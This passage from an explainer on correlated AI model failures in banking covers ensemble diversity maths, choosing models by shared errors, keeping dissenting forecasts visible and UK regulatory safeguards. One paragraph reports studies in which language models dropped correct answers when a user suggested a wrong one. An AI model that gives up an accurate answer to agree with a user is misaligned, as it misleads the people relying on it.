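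The bank could catch the broken peg with a simple rule based on the input audit: sound an alarm whenever the exchange rate moves more than 1% from its fixed value. The alarm would never have gone off in 50 years, so people would probably take it seriously when it did. Inputs that normally vary are harder to monitor. With 600 monthly values on record, the next one has a 2 in 601 chance of being a new high or low, if the values are independent and nothing has changed. With 50 independent inputs, at least one will reach a new high or low in about 15% of months. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. A bank could reduce the number of false alarms by setting alarms only on inputs that the audit has linked to large possible losses.

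An alarm on the exchange rate would still come too late for most of the bank's lending. If its loans last ten years, a month of new lending is less than 1% of the total. Declining to predict can keep the bank from making more bad loans, but it still holds the loans it has already made. If all twenty banks stop lending on the day the peg breaks, that could also cause more defaults. The audit could have identified the same weakness decades earlier, when the bank could still have limited its foreign-currency lending.

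## Reducing simultaneous mistakes

An audit or an alarm protects one bank at a time. All twenty banks can still make the same mistake unless some of their models differ from the rest in a way that makes their forecasts more accurate.

### When disagreement helps

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much an average gains from disagreement between the forecasts in it:

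squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared difference between the forecasts and their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby call it the ambiguity, so the formula is known as the ambiguity decomposition. It can be derived by writing each forecast's error as the mean forecast's error minus that forecast's difference from the mean, then squaring these errors and averaging them. The cross terms cancel because the differences from the mean sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the derivation line by line.

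Suppose the true loss is 10, and three groups of models forecast it:

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 2, 10, 15 | 9 | 29.67 | 28.67 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 41.67 | 16.67 | 25 |

The forecasts 2, 10 and 15 are individually worse than 4, 5 and 6, but their average is much better because they fall on both sides of the truth. The forecasts 0, 5 and 10 are also spread out, but this doesn't help because their average is still 5. Extra spread helps only if it moves the average towards the truth, so some of the new forecasts must be beyond the truth or at least closer to it.

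When the peg breaks and 12% of loans default, the banks' forecasts center on 3%, with a spread of about 1 percentage point. Their average squared error is 82, and averaging the forecasts reduces it by only 1 because they differ so little. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that models in a strongly biased group give similar outputs, even on inputs outside their training data.

Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the average squared error can never be smaller than the spread, which anyone can calculate before the outcome is known. Widely scattered forecasts must include some bad ones, although forecasts that agree closely may all be bad. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose new training data. From 800 random inputs, they added the one on which their five networks disagreed most, and the networks learned faster than with randomly chosen examples. This procedure would never lead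 the twenty banks to collect data on a broken peg, because their models agree about it.

The original formula applies only to squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to many other measures of error, each with its own way of combining forecasts.

### What each kind of variety can repair

The easiest way to get a different model is to train the same design again from new random starting weights. This takes only computing time, but it fixes only mistakes that came from the starting weights. It did not help the weather networks trained without strong cyclones, which all forecast that Hurricane Lee would stay moderate.

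Giving each model a different part of the data also protects against quirks of particular examples, but each model then has less to learn from. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each. Their average prediction was about as accurate as when every network was trained on all 200. In other set-ups the error went up or down, and Krogh and Vedelsby could not say when the method would help. However the twenty banks divided their loans, every part would come from the 50 years of the peg, so no model would have data from a time without it.

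A different architecture changes how a model extrapolates and which patterns it learns easily. For example, voting among programs written by language models worked better when the programs came from several models. But the AI weather models that all underestimated record heat also had different architectures.

Developers can also train a group of models together and reward disagreement:

training loss = average squared error − λ × spread

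With λ = 0, each model in effect trains alone. With λ = 1, the loss equals the squared error of the average prediction, so individual models can become very inaccurate as long as their errors cancel. With λ above 1, the models could lower the loss without limit by moving their predictions further apart. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off, because more diversity can raise the models' average error. That higher error is a serious problem if each bank uses only one model from the group, because its customers are exposed to that model's errors even if they cancel out in the group average.

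This reward doesn't make the models treat the exchange rate differently either, because it is calculated on training cases that all have the same rate. A developer could add invented cases with a broken peg and reward the models for disagreeing on those. Their forecasts might then range from 1% to 30%, which would at least show that the past data don't determine the effect of a broken peg, though not which forecast was right.

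Data from elsewhere can fill gaps in a model's training data. Examples from other oceans partly did this for the weather networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific. Similarly, a bank can buy loan data from a country whose currency fell, which helps if borrowers there resemble its own.

There may be no data anywhere on a new mechanism, in which case only a different theory, or a simulation built on one, can produce a different forecast. The household-budget forecast of 20% defaults was one example. No past case could confirm that forecast, and a bank that relied on a wrong theory would make worse loans than its rivals in ordinary years.

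Tieman and Markou borrow the term "response diversity" from ecology, where it describes parts of a system that do the same job but react differently to a disturbance. The banks need this diversity, but twenty models with different designs don't provide it if they all give the exchange rate zero effect.

### Choosing models by how they fail together

A user can measure how often models fail together and choose models accordingly, rather than assume that models from different makers make different errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tried this with twelve language models that judged whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. They used 80% of 8,366 such judgements to learn how the models' errors overlapped and the rest to test the result.

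Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers add the most information about the truth to the answers of those already chosen. To combine the answers, it looks up which verdict was usually right when the chosen models gave the same pattern of answers in the past. Knowing that two models often make the same mistake can therefore help, because the method can learn to overrule them.

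Five models chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of the test, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. A cruder method that penalised similar answers included a model that was right only 66% of the time, and the method's error levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model was wrong on about 17%, so using four extra models reduced the error by well under one percentage point. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that if errors were independent, the most accurate models would always be the best choice.

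In this test, knowing which company made each model helped in judging how independent a pair was. Models from the same company had correlations of about 0.7–0.8, compared with about 0.4–0.5 for models from different companies. However, correlations between companies rose to 0.6–0.7 on a general-knowledge test, and the average over all pairs was 0.90 on film reviews. Two models that are fairly independent on one task may therefore be nearly identical on another. Tieman and Markou's compression measure also helps, but only modestly.

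Turkmen and colleagues also calculated the lowest error that any number of models could reach. They used a copula, the type of formula with which rating agencies modelled mortgage defaults before 2008. If every model has error rate ε and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the limit is

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, so it is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. Reducing this correlation helps far more than adding models. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 17% when ρ = 0.8, 13% when ρ = 0.55 (the average in the medical test) and 6% when ρ = 0.3.

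The approach's weakness is that it needs many cases with known answers. Twelve models can give 4,096 patterns of yes and no, and Turkmen and colleagues had about 6,700 judgements from which to learn what each pattern meant. This is probably why using all twelve models was worse than using five. A bank has only one or two crises to learn from. It could measure how often its models fail together on a class of foreign crises that it kept out of training, but measuring this in its own quiet years would repeat the rating agencies' mistake.

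### Keeping dissent visible

Sometimes one model in a group is right, but the method of combining answers discards its answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

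At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on four-option questions, fifteen random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The result therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer. A correct answer somewhere in the group is useful only if there is a way to recognise it.

One way to reduce the effect of shared mistakes is to give more weight to models that have been more reliable in the past. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed seven models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent models. The most popular answer was right on 88.6% of questions, and the best single model was right on 95.3%. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions, including those in the same subject, gave the right answer on 96.2%. This was a small gain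 over the best single model, and it required questions with known answers. Such weights could do harm in a crisis with a new cause. For example, a bank's model trained on foreign data might have done slightly worse than the others in every quiet year, so its warning would count least.

Suppose nineteen banks forecast that 3% of loans will default and one forecasts 12%. The average is 3.45%, the median is 3%, and any method that discards outliers removes the warning. A regulator who receives all twenty forecasts can ask the bank that forecast 12% why its figure is higher, and may learn that its data include a currency crisis.

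Following up every dissent means investigating false alarms. If each of twenty models independently raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet years, at least one will do so in 33% of them. Waiting until two models agree cuts this to 6%, but then a bank that is the only one with the right data cannot trigger an investigation by itself. When a wrong forecast could lead to the collapse of a country's banking system, one needless investigation about every three quiet years seems reasonable. For forecasts on millions of individual loans, the threshold for investigating would have to be higher.

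Models' answers can also become less varied before anyone combines them. Nee and colleagues tested what happens when a user suggests a particular wrong answer to a model that has just given the right one. GPT-4o-mini abandoned its correct answer 4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 48%, and a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, every time. Models that discuss a question before answering may therefore give fewer independent answers than models that answer separately.

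### People who answer first

The same precaution makes sense for people. An analyst who sees the model's 3% forecast before making their own may settle near it, and the bank will then count one opinion as two. If the analyst writes down 12% and the reasons for it before seeing the model's forecast, others can still examine that original figure even if the analyst later compromises on 7.5%.

There is fairly strong evidence that people defer to machines. Nee and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from an automated system, which varies with trust, workload and screen design. They also cite work showing that social influence can make a crowd's estimates more alike and less accurate. Neither result shows how independent people's judgments remain when they answer first, and Nee's own experiments tested only models.

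Answering first prevents copying on that case, but Spiro's comparison of people and models suggested that they can still share older mistakes. An analyst who has worked under the peg for 30 years may be as confident in it as any model. Someone who has lived through a devaluation abroad would be a better choice, even with less experience of the bank's customers.

Independent judgement is also slow, and people may be less accurate than the model on ordinary loans. But analysts need practice to be much help when the model fails, so a bank could ask them to judge a random 2% of applications without seeing the model's score, and to forecast total losses themselves a few times a year.

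### Why banks end up with similar models

A bank that builds an unusual model pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the model's extra mistakes cost the bank $2 million a year, but the model lowers expected losses from a crisis by $10 million a year, a saving shared equally among the twenty banks. The bank that builds it would gain $0.5 million and lose $2 million, so no bank builds one, although the group would gain $8 million overall. The two firms in the hiring model faced a similar incentive.

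Banks can benefit from failing together. It is easier for a government to let one bank collapse than twenty, so a bank is more likely to be rescued if others made the same mistake. Its managers can also point out that everyone else made it.

Requiring banks to use different models could easily make things worse. Suppose a regulator orders ten of the banks to replace a model that is wrong on 5% of applications with one that is wrong on 8%. If each bank makes 100,000 decisions a year, together they will make 30,000 extra mistakes a year. If the second model was trained on the same record, it will also fail when the peg breaks, and the extra mistakes will have brought no benefit.

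A better rule would be based on the models' results. A regulator could test all the banks' models on a type of crisis missing from their training data, and require more capital from banks whose models failed when most of the others did. Each bank could then choose the cheapest way to make its model usefully different. But the banks might all train their models for the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the cases.

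### Safeguards for the whole system

Regulators can also reduce the harm from a shared mistake without changing any model. Britain has several such measures under way, but most of those in force deal with suppliers that stop working rather than suppliers whose forecasts are wrong.

The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party", which lets regulators oversee the services it sells to financial firms. In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not using these powers, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Treasury made its first four designations in July, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes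 five more, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform many investment firms use to manage their portfolios. The oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, and it aims to prevent disruption. Unlike a cloud failure, which is obvious within minutes, a shared error in a risk calculation could go unnoticed for years.

Regulators learn which models firms share partly from a survey that Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, describes as voluntary. The 2026 results cover 196 firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of the most important ones, and that the three largest suppliers of access to models accounted for 54% of reported relationships. The three largest suppliers' share was 44% in 2024, but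 the firms and questions changed, so Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care with such comparisons. To estimate the risk of models failing together, regulators would need to know which version of a model each firm uses, for which decisions, and what data it learned from.

System-wide stress tests address the problem more directly. In the earlier forced-selling example, each of the twenty funds had to sell $8 million of bonds after the bad news. Testing one fund alone would show only the 0.08% price fall caused by its own sales. The actual fall was 1.6%, which a test can find only by adding up the sales of all twenty funds.

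The Bank of England is running its second exercise of this kind, on private markets, and expects to finish it in 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), the scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies. The article adds that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise, but officials have not decided. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of operational resilience, but that test concerns cyberattacks and interrupted services.

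The Treasury Committee had called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the Bank is working with other countries to simulate when AI traders would herd, and that this work could explore how to design the traders' objectives to prevent herding. She also wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

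Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, so it is the safeguard that depends least on forecasts. In July 2026, the Bank of England proposed changes that would lower the leverage requirement for large domestic banks by about 0.2 percentage points, after the industry complained that the rules were too tight, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). A bank with £100 billion of assets would need about £200 million less capital. The consultation should end in 2027.

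Trading halts give buyers time to arrive. In the forced-selling example, the price fell much further when the funds sold faster than buyers could respond, so a well-timed halt could prevent much of the damage. But heavy losses can occur without triggering a halt. American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. In August 2007, the index never fell 3% on the days when the simulated quant strategy lost heavily.

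Brunnermeier is more sceptical, and calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" if people cannot understand the AI agents they are trying to stop. He proposes instead dividing markets into segments and preserving a human fallback. Segmentation would limit how far trouble spreads, but smaller markets have fewer buyers, so each sale would probably move prices more.

A fallback also has to work when it is needed. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published guidance saying it expects firms to keep fallback options and to know when they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* notes that the FCA proposed no new rules. In the 2026 survey, only a minority of firms had tested their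 plans for leaving a supplier. For AI systems they bought, 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 77% for those they built.

### The twenty banks under each remedy

Suppose the peg breaks, and a bank's forecast fails if it predicts fewer than half of the defaults that follow. A joint failure occurs when all twenty forecasts fail. Assume that a forecast based on one foreign crisis fails 40% of the time, one based on economic theory 30%, and one by analysts who have not seen a model's answer 50%. In each case, 10 percentage points of the failure rate come from a shared cause, such as a bankruptcy law that makes the home country unlike any other, and the remaining failures are independent.

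Each forecast fails a third of the time when the shared cause is absent, so with four foreign crises, for example, the chance of joint failure is 10% + 90% × (1/3)⁴ = 11%. For comparison, the table also shows a mistake caused only by bad luck in training, which affects one training run in ten.

| Remedy | Joint failure from bad luck in training | Joint failure when the peg breaks |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty banks use one supplier's model | 10% | 100% |
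| Separate training runs on the same record | almost 0% | 100% |
| Split samples, new architectures or rewarded disagreement | almost 0% | 100% |
| Analysts at one bank forecast first | almost 0% | 50% |
| All banks add data from the same foreign crisis | almost 0% | 40% |
| Half the banks use that data and half use theory | almost 0% | 17% |
| Banks use data from four different foreign crises | almost 0% | 11% |
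| Four foreign crises, theory and analysts | almost 0% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but the 100% figures follow mathematically if a variable never changed and the software sets its effect to about zero. The other figures depend mostly on the size of the shared cause. If it accounted for 30 points instead of 10, four foreign crises would still leave a 30% chance of joint failure, and a fifth crisis would hardly change it.

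Keeping banks from all being wrong together does not protect the ones whose forecasts are still wrong. If five banks forecast 12% and fifteen forecast 3%, the average is 5.25%, and a regulator who sees only that average may do nothing. The fifteen banks with low forecasts benefit only if someone notices the five higher forecasts and acts before the peg breaks.

The bank in the earlier reverse stress test failed if 34% of its foreign-currency loans defaulted. Raising its capital from 8% to 10% of its loans would raise that threshold to 44%. Halving its foreign-currency lending instead would raise it to 64%. Neither step requires anyone to predict what a broken peg would do to borrowers, but both would cost the bank or its customers money in every year that the peg held.
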